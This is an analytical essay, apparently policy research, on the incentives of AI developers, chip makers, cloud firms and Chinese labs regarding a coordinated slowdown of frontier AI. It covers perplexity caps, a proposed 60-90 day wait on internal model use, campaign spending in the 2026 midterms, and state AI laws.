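A leading developer still gains a great deal from speed. Its investors paid for growth, and it can take customers from any rival that hesitates. OpenAI called for limits in its November statement but also defended competition, saying that it drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power.

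Amodei wants the United States to maintain export controls on the chips that Chinese developers can buy, which would plainly weaken some of Anthropic's competitors. Mowshowitz lists three bills Amodei supports for restraining China. Amodei's stated reason is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Many people with no shares in Anthropic hold the same view, so the commercial benefit does not establish his motive.

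### Developers who are behind, and users of open models

A slowdown could give a developer that is behind time to catch up, or it could shut that developer out permanently. Allyn (2026) reports in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that critics fear the largest companies would consolidate their power just as many others were trying to catch up with them.

The accord that Zuckerberg drafted suits Meta's position because it sets no speed limit, so Meta can go on catching up. Musk's endorsement of Amodei's essay is harder to interpret because he did not say what kind of limit he meant. SpaceXAI would gain from a limit that held back only the leaders and lose from one that held everyone where they were.

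Businesses that use open-weight models also have a stake in whether AI development slows. These models are generally cheaper, and companies can adapt them with their own data. According to Olson, Chinese start-ups made most of the best ones, and some American firms use them both to save money and to protect themselves against frontier developers that might one day become competitors. These firms could benefit if the leading developers slowed down, since open models would have time to narrow the gap. But Olson expects that an attempt to control AI could bring restrictions on Chinese models, and that many American businesses might revolt. They would be acting to keep their costs down and stay independent, whatever they thought about safety.

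### Chip makers, cloud firms and start-ups

Nvidia has the clearest interest in speed. Developers buy more chips when each fears falling behind, and open models bring in customers who run AI on their own machines. Chief executive Jensen Huang's support for open models is consistent with this interest. A slowdown would reduce orders for chips to train new models, though Nvidia would still sell chips for running existing ones.

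Cloud firms have more protection from a slowdown. Anthropic must pay for much of the computing it has reserved even if it trains no new models, so a cloud firm would lose future contracts before it lost present income, unless its customer ran out of money. Some of these firms also have divided interests. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, has also embraced open-weight models, which makes sense for a company that can rent computers to the users of either. Anthropic is both a customer and a rival of Google.

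Start-ups that train their own models worry less about the speed limit than about the cost of complying with it. If the required tests cost $10 million a year, they would take about 0.015% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace, but half the revenue of a start-up with sales of $20 million. A law that exempted small developers would remove most of this burden. Start-ups that build products on other companies' models worry instead that the next general model will do what their product does. A slowdown would give them more time before that happens.

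### Chinese developers

Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba would gain ground if only American companies slowed down. President Trump made this point in September, saying that China was the only country the campaign against AI would please, inews24 reports. But the Chinese developers could lose American customers if Washington restricted their models because China had refused to join the slowdown. A treaty binding both countries would take away their chance to gain the lead, but it would also end the risk of American developers pulling further ahead.

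Chinese developers have taken few public positions on joint action. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. No Chinese developer joined the White House accord, but that was an agreement between a president and six American companies, not one open to all developers.

The table sets each group's interest in a delay in building against what it has said.

| Actor | Gain from delay | Gain from speed | Public position | Does it fit the interest? |
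|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders (Anthropic, OpenAI) | A preserved lead, less spending on training, continuing revenue | Customers taken from slower rivals, and growth that supports the share price | Shared limits, with small steps taken alone | Yes if everyone slows at once, less so if followers may catch up |
| Developers behind (Meta, SpaceXAI) | Time to draw level, if the limit holds only the leaders | A chance to catch up without anyone's permission | Meta drafted an accord with no speed limit, and Musk backed the September call | Meta's does, and SpaceXAI's depends on the terms |
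| Open-weight developers and their business users | Time for open models to match closed ones | Cheaper and better models they can adapt | For open models | Yes, if a slowdown would restrict those models |
| Nvidia | Little | More orders for chips | For open models, and signed the accord | Yes |
| Cloud firms (Microsoft, Google, Amazon) | Income from existing contracts without building as much | New contracts and more valuable stakes in developers | Microsoft favours open models, and Google's AI chief backs a slower pace | Microsoft's does, and Google has interests on both sides |
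| Start-ups | Time before a general model replaces their product | Better models to build on | No common position | Varies with the product |
| Chinese developers | Ground gained if only American companies slow | A chance to lead, and foreign customers | Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, and none joined the accord | Too little evidence |

### Whether a slowdown freezes the lead

Olson reports that Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have repeatedly pointed out that a slowdown brokered by the leading developers could preserve their lead. The effect on their lead would depend on the kind of limit.

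Suppose that a leading developer's capability is 10, a follower's is 7, and each gains 1 point a month when it races. These numbers are invented to illustrate the effects of different rules over six months.

| Rule | Leader after six months | Follower after six months | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, and both race | 16 | 13 | 3 |
| Everyone stops | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Everyone goes at half speed | 13 | 10 | 3 |
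| Nobody may pass the leader's starting level | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The leader goes at half speed, and the follower races until it draws level | 13 | 13 | 0 |

Sacks and Gurley are right about limits that apply to everyone at once. Halving everyone's speed leaves the follower 3 points behind but doubles the time it needs to cover that distance from three months to six, so the leader can sell the better product for longer. Their claim fails if followers may continue until they catch up, because the leader would then be giving up its advantage, as it does in the economic model in which a leader sometimes waits for its rival.

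The table also shows that a freeze harms followers only if they would otherwise be catching up. With equal speeds, the gap is 3 points whether everyone races or everyone stops. If the leader's own AI raised the leader's speed to 1.5 points a month, six months of racing would widen the gap to 6, and the follower would be better off with a freeze. If the follower were faster, at 1.3 points a month, racing would cut the gap to 1.2, and a freeze would prevent that progress.

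Anthropic's recent acceleration would leave behind any rival that had not sped up as much, but inews24 describes Chinese companies as closing in rapidly. The same slowdown rule could therefore protect one follower from being left behind and keep another from catching up.

A cap can also make companies look more equal than they are. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that developers would have an incentive to keep discovering better training methods that they were not yet allowed to use. This stock of unused progress is called an overhang. A company with a large overhang could leap ahead as soon as the cap rose or it broke the rule. The company with the most researchers would probably build up the largest overhang, so its lead could vanish under the cap and return afterwards. The methods could also leak to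 rivals, who would get them for nothing.

### Why a lasting agreement is harder to reach

Companies that all prefer some slowdown to none can still disagree about its terms. James Fearon, a political scientist, examined this problem among states in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). He divided cooperation into two stages, in which the parties first bargain over terms and then enforce them. If they expect to deal with each other for a long time, enforcement is easier because a party that cheats has more future cooperation to lose. But bargaining is harder because the terms will also apply for a long time, so each party has more reason to hold out for terms it likes.

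A simplified example, with numbers that are not Fearon's, shows the size of the effect. Two developers each want a different yardstick. Getting its own way is worth d a month to a developer for the T months that the agreement lasts, and each month without an agreement costs each of them c. Neither knows when the other will give in. A developer will wait another month if the chance that its rival gives in during that month, multiplied by the prize dT, is at least c. The two sides are in balance when each gives in at the rate c/(dT) a month, and the average wait for an agreement is then

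dT / (2c)

If d is 1 and c is 4, a six-month agreement takes an average of three weeks to reach, and a five-year agreement takes seven and a half months.

Patience can therefore help developers keep to a slow pace once they have adopted it, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of a race. But in Fearon's account, it also makes them take longer to adopt it. Fear of a disaster shortens the wait, because it raises c, the loss from each month without an agreement. A developer that thinks the danger is small can hold out longer.

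The events of 2026 fit this pattern, although they do not prove that it caused them. Six companies agreed in September to a one-page accord with no penalties and no limit on speed. When OpenAI proposed a measure that might stop a model, a rival published detailed objections within two weeks. Companies have little reason to argue over a promise that does not constrain them, so a dispute about details may suggest that they expect a rule to affect them. It may also mean that the rule is badly designed.

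### The dispute over perplexity

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed a series of limits, each of which developers could pass only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. That principle does not specify where the limits are. The proposed measure for them came eight days earlier, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026).

Perplexity measures how surprised a model is by text it has not seen. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to each token before seeing it. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, and there are N of them, then

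perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N )

The quantity inside the outer brackets is the pretraining loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better, so a cap on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures and acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood, but he thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz thanked OpenAI for accepting a real disadvantage and called on Anthropic to publish its scores too. Kaplan published Anthropic's scores four days later.

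Kaplan replied with three objections. The first was that loss misses what a model learns from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, gives the supporting figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored lower on capability, 137 against 149. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

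His second objection was that developers could easily worsen their score without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any word containing that letter, so its perplexity would be infinite. More subtly, if the model with a perplexity of 4 gave a probability of one in a million to 1% of tokens, its perplexity would rise to 4.53, which is 13% worse, although the model would be just as good at everything else. Auditors could look for such tricks in the training methods and data, but they would have to decide whether an unusual design was a trick or a real improvement.

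Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan works for OpenAI's closest rival, but people with less at stake had made similar points. Almost two years earlier, Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that lawmakers were relying on the scale of pretraining just as companies turned to other ways of improving models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning. A cap on perplexity could have missed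 much of that acceleration. Pachocki himself had named advances outside pretraining as a problem with his proposal.

Larsen and colleagues still favour the cap. They see the gap as a reason to add further limits, and think the companies could amend a first standard as its faults appeared. By Fearon's reasoning, this would also make bargaining easier, because a developer that lost the argument over the first standard would not be bound by the result permanently. Larsen and colleagues add that the proposal needs a reasonable third party to judge compliance, which Pachocki had not named.

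### Whom a perplexity cap would bind

OpenAI's history suggests that a cap could affect it severely or barely at all. Mowshowitz reads the published figures as showing that its pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then improved sharply by GPT-6.2, and that an unreleased model is further ahead. A cap at the level of GPT-6.2 would stop OpenAI in an area where it has recently made rapid progress, while a cap just above the unreleased model would let it keep that progress. OpenAI could adapt to either, since it has already made much better models for years without much improvement in pretraining.

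Kaplan's main objections were to loopholes in the cap, which Anthropic could have used as easily as anyone. That counts against the obvious commercial suspicion that he wanted to spare his company an awkward limit. Anthropic would have done well to accept OpenAI's proposal and say nothing if it is especially strong in reinforcement learning, but his objection served it better if it is weaker there than OpenAI. The published figures do not show which is true.

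Alongside loss, Kaplan would track what a model can do after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed publishing the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. A limit on automated research could constrain Anthropic early, since the company has already met its own threshold for accelerated progress. This is some evidence that Anthropic did not choose its measures purely to favour itself. It would still have an advantage if everyone adopted a scoring system that it had designed and knew best.

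Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also wants to track AI's share of the work on new models and people's ability to monitor those models. He thinks both deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

A cap on pretraining would not freeze the leaders' advantage, because developers behind them could keep improving until they reached it. Start-ups that take an open-weight model and train it further would barely be affected, because they do not do the pretraining. Chip makers would lose some orders for pretraining but could sell more chips for reinforcement learning. The companies closest to the cap would give up the most, and they are also the ones negotiating where to set it.

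### The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days

Amodei's proposal would limit a different part of the process. A company could train a new frontier model and sell it to customers, but its researchers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next one.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait on its own. The wait lasts 14 days and covers "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", according to the commitment quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). During that time, Anthropic may use the model for other work, including safety research. The period could grow, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

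Häggström was almost speechless at how small the offer was. He supposed that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and far more dangerous systems, in which case six waits of 14 days would total 84 days.

Even that sum assumes that research stops during each wait, when it continues with the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, allowed for this by using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. They found that a 14-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by just 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126, because the previous model is only slightly worse. If the effect were proportional, a 90-day wait would delay it by about 190 days, less than the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped in September pacing might add.

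A 60-day wait would slow a company's research about as much whether it finished a new model every three months or once a year, because either way its research tools would be 60 days older on average than they would otherwise have been. The wait would slow research more if each model is much better than the last and if models do much of the research. On that basis, it would slow Anthropic and OpenAI more than developers that still rely mainly on people.

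If the law used Anthropic's wording, it would also leave followers free, since a model that only matched the leaders would not advance the frontier. Each company would then have a reason to argue that its latest model was no real advance. Companies could also dispute the starting point. Anthropic counts from the end of training, so a developer could try to use a partly trained version before then.

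The wait Anthropic proposes for everyone is four to six times as long as the one it has accepted alone. This is what one would expect from a collective action problem, because Anthropic does not lose ground to American rivals if they wait too. The shorter wait did not alarm investors. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. They may have risen for other reasons, but a short pause in one use of a new model, without a pause in sales, was never likely to cost shareholders much.

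Chinese developers would gain the most from a 60-day wait that applied only in the United States. They could gain about four months, according to Gould and Bostock's figures. Amodei's rule is that democracies should slow down by no more than their lead over China, so the wait is acceptable under that rule if the lead is longer than four months. Outsiders will find the lead hard to judge while the leading developers keep their strongest models unreleased.

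## Lobbying and campaign money

Companies that want different terms for a slowdown can also spend money to help elect the people who will write them. AI developers, their executives and their investors put large sums into the 2026 American elections, on opposing sides. A developer that dislikes the race it is in should be spending money to get rules that bind its rivals as well as itself, so looking at its spending helps test whether it means what it says in public.

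### Why a few firms organise more easily than the public

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a small group often defeats a large one that has more at stake in total. Suppose a rule would cost five firms $1 billion and save 340 million Americans $3.4 billion. Each firm stands to lose $200 million, so any one of them would gain by spending $50 million to stop the rule, even if the other four paid nothing. Each American stands to gain only $10, too little to justify an afternoon of writing to Congress, and would get it anyway if other people wrote, so the rule fails even though it would do more good than harm.

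Each member of the public may have far more than $10 at stake in AI, because a catastrophe could kill them. The argument still applies, since one person's letter or donation barely changes that risk. The industry also has few members and a lot of money. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to campaign and advocacy groups before the midterms.

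But those donors do not all want the same thing. The $180 million includes money from Anthropic, which pays for the campaign for stricter rules. Mancur Olson allowed for this case when he argued that a member of a group will sometimes pay for something that benefits everyone if its own share of the benefit is large enough.

The public also organised in 2026, mostly over data centres. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. A data centre's harms fall on the people who live near it, so each of them has a strong reason to act, much as a firm does. Candidates did some of the organising too, because a politician can win office by appealing to many voters who each have a small grievance. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found ads about holding technology companies to account in 136 races for Congress and governor, at an estimated cost of $60 million. It had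 found only two ads mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. The most common themes of the 2026 ads were the cost of living and corruption. Tech Oversight campaigns against those companies and wants Democrats to keep using the message, but anyone can check the ads. So far, fewer people have organised over the pace of frontier AI development, which does not threaten the electricity bills of any particular group.

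### The campaign groups and their donors

Leading the Future, the industry's largest campaign network, started in August 2025 and has received more than $140 million. It is a group of super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with the candidates they support. It wants light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state AI laws. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, is also a donor.

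The network copied its method from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who favour unwelcome rules and rewarding friendly ones in both parties. Leading the Future has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found that the Democratic arm praised a candidate in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", while another ad in the super PACs' campaigns called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Such ads may earn a candidate's gratitude, but these slogans aren't about AI, so they do nothing to persuade voters that AI needs less regulation.

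Meta concentrated on the states. In 2025 it set up one super PAC for California, with $20 million, and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for races in other states. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state politics. Totals for congressional races exclude this money, so they understate what the industry spent.

Two former members of Congress founded Public First to counter Leading the Future. It also has an arm for each party, and a linked nonprofit, Public First Action. The nonprofit's aims include more openness from AI companies, export controls on chips, and keeping state laws unless Congress passes a strong federal standard, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the nonprofit had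 raised over $80 million by the end of June. Anthropic gave $20 million in February and another $20 million in July, at most two-fifths of the total including the July gift.

Anthropic (2026) barred the nonprofit from using either gift to influence an election. That restriction has limited effect if the nonprofit can spend other donors' money on campaigns and Anthropic's on everything else. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the super PAC network, which has no such restriction. In April, the company also set up a conventional political action committee. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reports that employees fund it voluntarily, up to $5,000 each a year.

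Public First Action does not publish its donor list. An article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office quotes Brad Carson, one of the group's founders, as saying that employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X have contributed. According to the article, both networks accept some safeguards, and their positions on protecting children overlap. They disagree mainly about the role of the states.

### What the money bought in the midterms

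AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million, according to Gage's figures from federal filings up to 6 November. Groups that favour safety rules or attack the industry outspent the industry's side by $44.4 million to $27.9 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, using a separate tracker run by the writer Molly White. Both totals may rise, because the groups' post-election reports were not due until 3 December.

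Leading the Future spent only a fraction of its $140 million on congressional candidates and had just over $20 million left after the election. Some of the rest went to state politics, including a group backing Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, according to WYSU (2026). The network also runs an advocacy group, Build American AI, which has paid social media influencers to promote its views.

Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, ran in the Democratic primary for a safe congressional seat in Manhattan. By Sledge's count, the two main networks spent $21.3 million on that contest, 42% of their total for all the primaries. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher. The industry removed an opponent from the race, but Lasher had also campaigned for AI safety rules. Bores's supporters gained less, despite spending more than twice as much as his opponents.

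| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, $8.1 million against Bores; three other groups, nearly $19 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Groups linked to Leading the Future, $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Rogers lost |
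| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Collins lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her in November | Buckhout lost |
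| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in his primary | Ricketts won |

The figure of nearly $19 million comes from Arizona Capitol Times (2026). *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) is the source for most of the November results and sums. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group allied with Leading the Future. Guardrails Alliance describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI rules.

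Most of the Republicans on the list lost in a Democratic landslide, regardless of who paid for their ads. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Gage cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Both can be true, since a voter can care about data centres without changing their vote because of them. All eleven candidates targeted by Guardrails Alliance and a similar group lost, but this is weak evidence of the groups' influence because the candidates might have lost anyway.

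Win rates can also overstate a group's influence. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows how Fairshake could advertise a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also put most of its general election money into safe seats. Sledge found that, by late October, the AI networks had spent only 5% of their money on contested general election races, and campaign finance experts told him that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

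The main purpose may have been to frighten other politicians. White said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, but that the winning side could use the Bores race as a warning to other candidates. If so, the warning did not work well. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Utah Republican Doug Fiefia refused to drop an AI transparency bill under White House pressure, attacked the super PACs by name and won his June race for the state senate. Ads against the technology companies then ran in 136 races.

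The technology industry's campaign money did better in races that drew less attention. Wolffe (2026) reports in *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* that at least nine Democrats backed by technology companies won seats in California's legislature. California passed the first American law on frontier AI safety, so those nine seats could matter more to developers than a Senate seat in South Carolina.

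### State laws from SB 1047 to the RAISE Act

The earliest bill came closest to setting a shared limit. In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. It applied to every company doing business in California, wherever it was based, so no developer would have had to hold back alone.

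OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, the AI safety bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in California. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Elon Musk supported the bill. Anthropic said it would support the bill only if Wiener amended it, and asked in particular that the state not be able to penalise developers before harm had occurred or was imminent. In August Wiener narrowed that power, dropped a proposed new regulator and removed the penalty of perjury for false statements. He also replaced the duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it. The legislature passed the bill by wide margins. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that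 it singled out models by size and not by how people used them.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required much less of developers. It makes large developers publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. A version from the summer of 2025 would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill that September. In August, OpenAI had written to Newsom asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it followed the European Union's code of practice or had a testing agreement with the federal government. The final text has a narrower provision that lets a developer meet its duty to report incidents by following a federal rule that California has found to be at least as strict. After Newsom signed the law, Meta called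 it a positive step.

New York's RAISE Act started out stronger. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Anthropic's Jack Clark complained that the bill was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after the legislature's leaders had agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. The rewrite removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the result. By then Leading the Future, with money from OpenAI's president, had chosen Bores as its first target because he wrote the bill.

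In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says that Anthropic helped to pass SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 in Illinois. The record supports this for SB 53, but Anthropic publicly doubted the strong version of the RAISE Act and supported the weak one. Amodei says transparency laws were preferable because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have missed them. That argument is reasonable, and it also suited a company that would have had to obey the rules. In the same essay, Amodei now asks for mandatory outside testing and for government power to block a model's release, which is close to what SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act would have provided.

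### Federal attempts to override the states

Federal law can override state law. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to relieve developers of the growing number of state AI bills in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing their own AI laws. Several large technology companies supported the ban, while Amodei publicly opposed it. The Senate removed it from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

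President Trump tried another approach in December 2025, signing an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan again proposed overriding state laws, in a draft bill that also included federal rules. Leading the Future spent $259,000 in support of Obernolte's campaign.

A single national law can be strong. Joint limits on frontier AI would work better at the federal level, since a developer could otherwise look for a lenient state, and companies reasonably object to complying with fifty sets of rules. But if Congress overrides state laws before writing a federal standard, developers would have a period with almost no binding rules and lose their main reason to want a federal law. Anthropic's position, that states should keep their laws until a strong federal standard exists,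 would preserve that reason. Hashim thinks strong AI legislation has become much more likely since the Democrats' victory, though any bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### A child-safety coalition with one funder

Companies can also help write the rules before a legislature sees them. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed a California bill on children's use of AI chatbots. The advocacy group Common Sense Media, which had sponsored the bill, then proposed a ballot measure with similar protections. OpenAI responded with a rival measure. In January 2026 the two organisations announced a joint measure. Other child-safety groups objected that it would shield AI companies from lawsuits.

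They put the measure on hold and turned to negotiating with the legislature. A new body, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, would gather support for that effort. As of April, OpenAI was its only funder and had pledged $10 million. Some child-safety groups that the coalition asked to endorse its priorities said they had not known how deeply OpenAI was involved. At least two withdrew when they found out.

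The priorities were vague and mostly uncontroversial, and OpenAI should take part in the discussion because it knows more than most legislators about how children use its product. But lawmakers who see a list of child-safety groups will assume that the proposal came from people with no stake in it, and will look less closely for what it leaves out, such as liability. OpenAI could have avoided this by putting its name on the first email.

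### Public statements beside the money

For 2024, Meta reported spending $24.4 million on federal lobbying, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. These reports are a poor guide to the companies' sincerity, because companies have to disclose only which bills they lobbied on, not which side they took. Campaign donations and positions on particular bills are more revealing.

| Company | Public position on joint limits in 2026 | Money on record | Position on state bills |
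|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A law with outside testing, power to block models and a speed limit | $40 million to Public First Action; $1 million from Amodei to Public First | Sought to narrow SB 1047, backed SB 53, backed the RAISE Act once amended |
| OpenAI | Shared limits on capability | $10 million pledged to the child-safety coalition; $25 million from the Brockmans to Leading the Future | Opposed SB 1047, sought other ways to comply with SB 53, welcomed the amended RAISE Act |
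| Google | DeepMind's head endorsed a slower pace | Not a leading donor to either network | Opposed SB 1047 |
| Meta | Drafted an accord with no speed limit | $65 million planned for state politics | Opposed SB 1047, accepted SB 53 after it passed |
| SpaceXAI | Musk endorsed the September call | No known spending on AI limits | Musk backed SB 1047 |

Anthropic comes closest to paying for what it says it wants. It made its first gift in the same month that it made its promise to pause conditional on its rivals, as a company trapped in a race might do. The July announcement asked for governments to have a way to slow or block the deployment of dangerous models, but not for a limit on the speed of development. Amodei proposed such a limit only in September, and no recorded gift from Anthropic since then has been for that purpose. Some of the money also supports export controls. $40 million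 is about five hours of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace, which is too little to show whether the company is desperate for a binding law or wants a good reputation with people who are.

OpenAI's record is harder to reconcile with its statements. In November Brockman signed a call for shared limits on AI, though he had been one of the largest donors to a network that spent $8.1 million against a legislator for writing a safety law. He has described his political spending as serving OpenAI's mission, and the company's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, advised him on it and held talks with Andreessen Horowitz before the network started. This weakens any defense that the donation was personal. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, a criticism of its results more than its aims.

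Brockman may have changed his mind after the Hugging Face breach, as many people in the industry did that summer. His gifts to Leading the Future came before his call for limits. If he did change his mind, he could easily show it by publicly asking the group, as one of its largest donors, to support candidates who favour the limits he has proposed. Leading the Future still has its $20 million, and a new Congress meets in January.

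Meta's spending matches its statements, since it has not asked for a slower pace and has spent money to elect friendlier state politicians. Musk supported SB 1047 when it might have constrained his own company, which counts in his favour, but he has not been seen to spend money on a successor bill. Google's silence is the least informative. Fortune (2026) reported in June that AI companies had got very little for their money across 35 elections, so Google may have stayed out simply because it thought the spending was a waste.

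## Reputation and the cost of changing position

People who have publicly backed a forecast or a strategy lose face when they reverse it. If Brockman asked Leading the Future to back candidates who favour limits on AI, he would show that he has changed his mind, but he would also be admitting that his $25 million had gone to the wrong cause. People in this position may also resist a good plan because a rival would get the credit. Either concern can block an agreement even when nobody would lose money by it.

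### Standing by a bad decision

In 1976, the psychologist Barry Staw tested whether people put more money into a failing project when they chose it themselves. In his paper, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, 240 business students played a finance executive at a company with two divisions. Half of them chose which division should get $10 million for research, and the rest read that an earlier executive had made the choice. Staw then told each student that the chosen division had done well or badly, and asked them to split another $20 million between the two divisions.

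Students who had chosen the division themselves and seen it fail gave it about $13 million. The other three groups gave the chosen division between $8 million and $10 million. Failure led people to give more only when they had made the original choice, which Staw explained as an attempt to justify that choice.

Later results were mixed. In 1993 the marketing researcher J. Scott Armstrong and two colleagues reported little sign of the effect in seven comparisons with 365 people. Three of the comparisons repeated Staw's design directly. A 2012 meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues found that responsibility for the first decision raised later commitment on average.

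Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput also looked for the effect outside the laboratory. They followed 132 Californian banks over nine years and found that banks recognised more of their bad loans after senior executives left. New managers may find it easier to admit a mistake that was not theirs, although they also have a selfish reason to blame losses on their predecessors. The leading AI companies have had little turnover of this kind. Amodei, Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Zuckerberg are all founders who still lead the work they started, and Anthropic's founders hold enough votes to stay.

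### Why each side thinks its own terms are fair

In the 1990s Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues studied why people fail to settle disputes when settling would benefit both sides. They gave pairs of students the same 27 pages of evidence from a Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each pair had 30 minutes to agree on a payment, and delay cost both students money. If they failed, the driver would pay what a real judge had awarded after reading the same evidence. Before negotiating, each student privately guessed the judge's award, with a bonus for accuracy, and wrote down what they considered a fair settlement.

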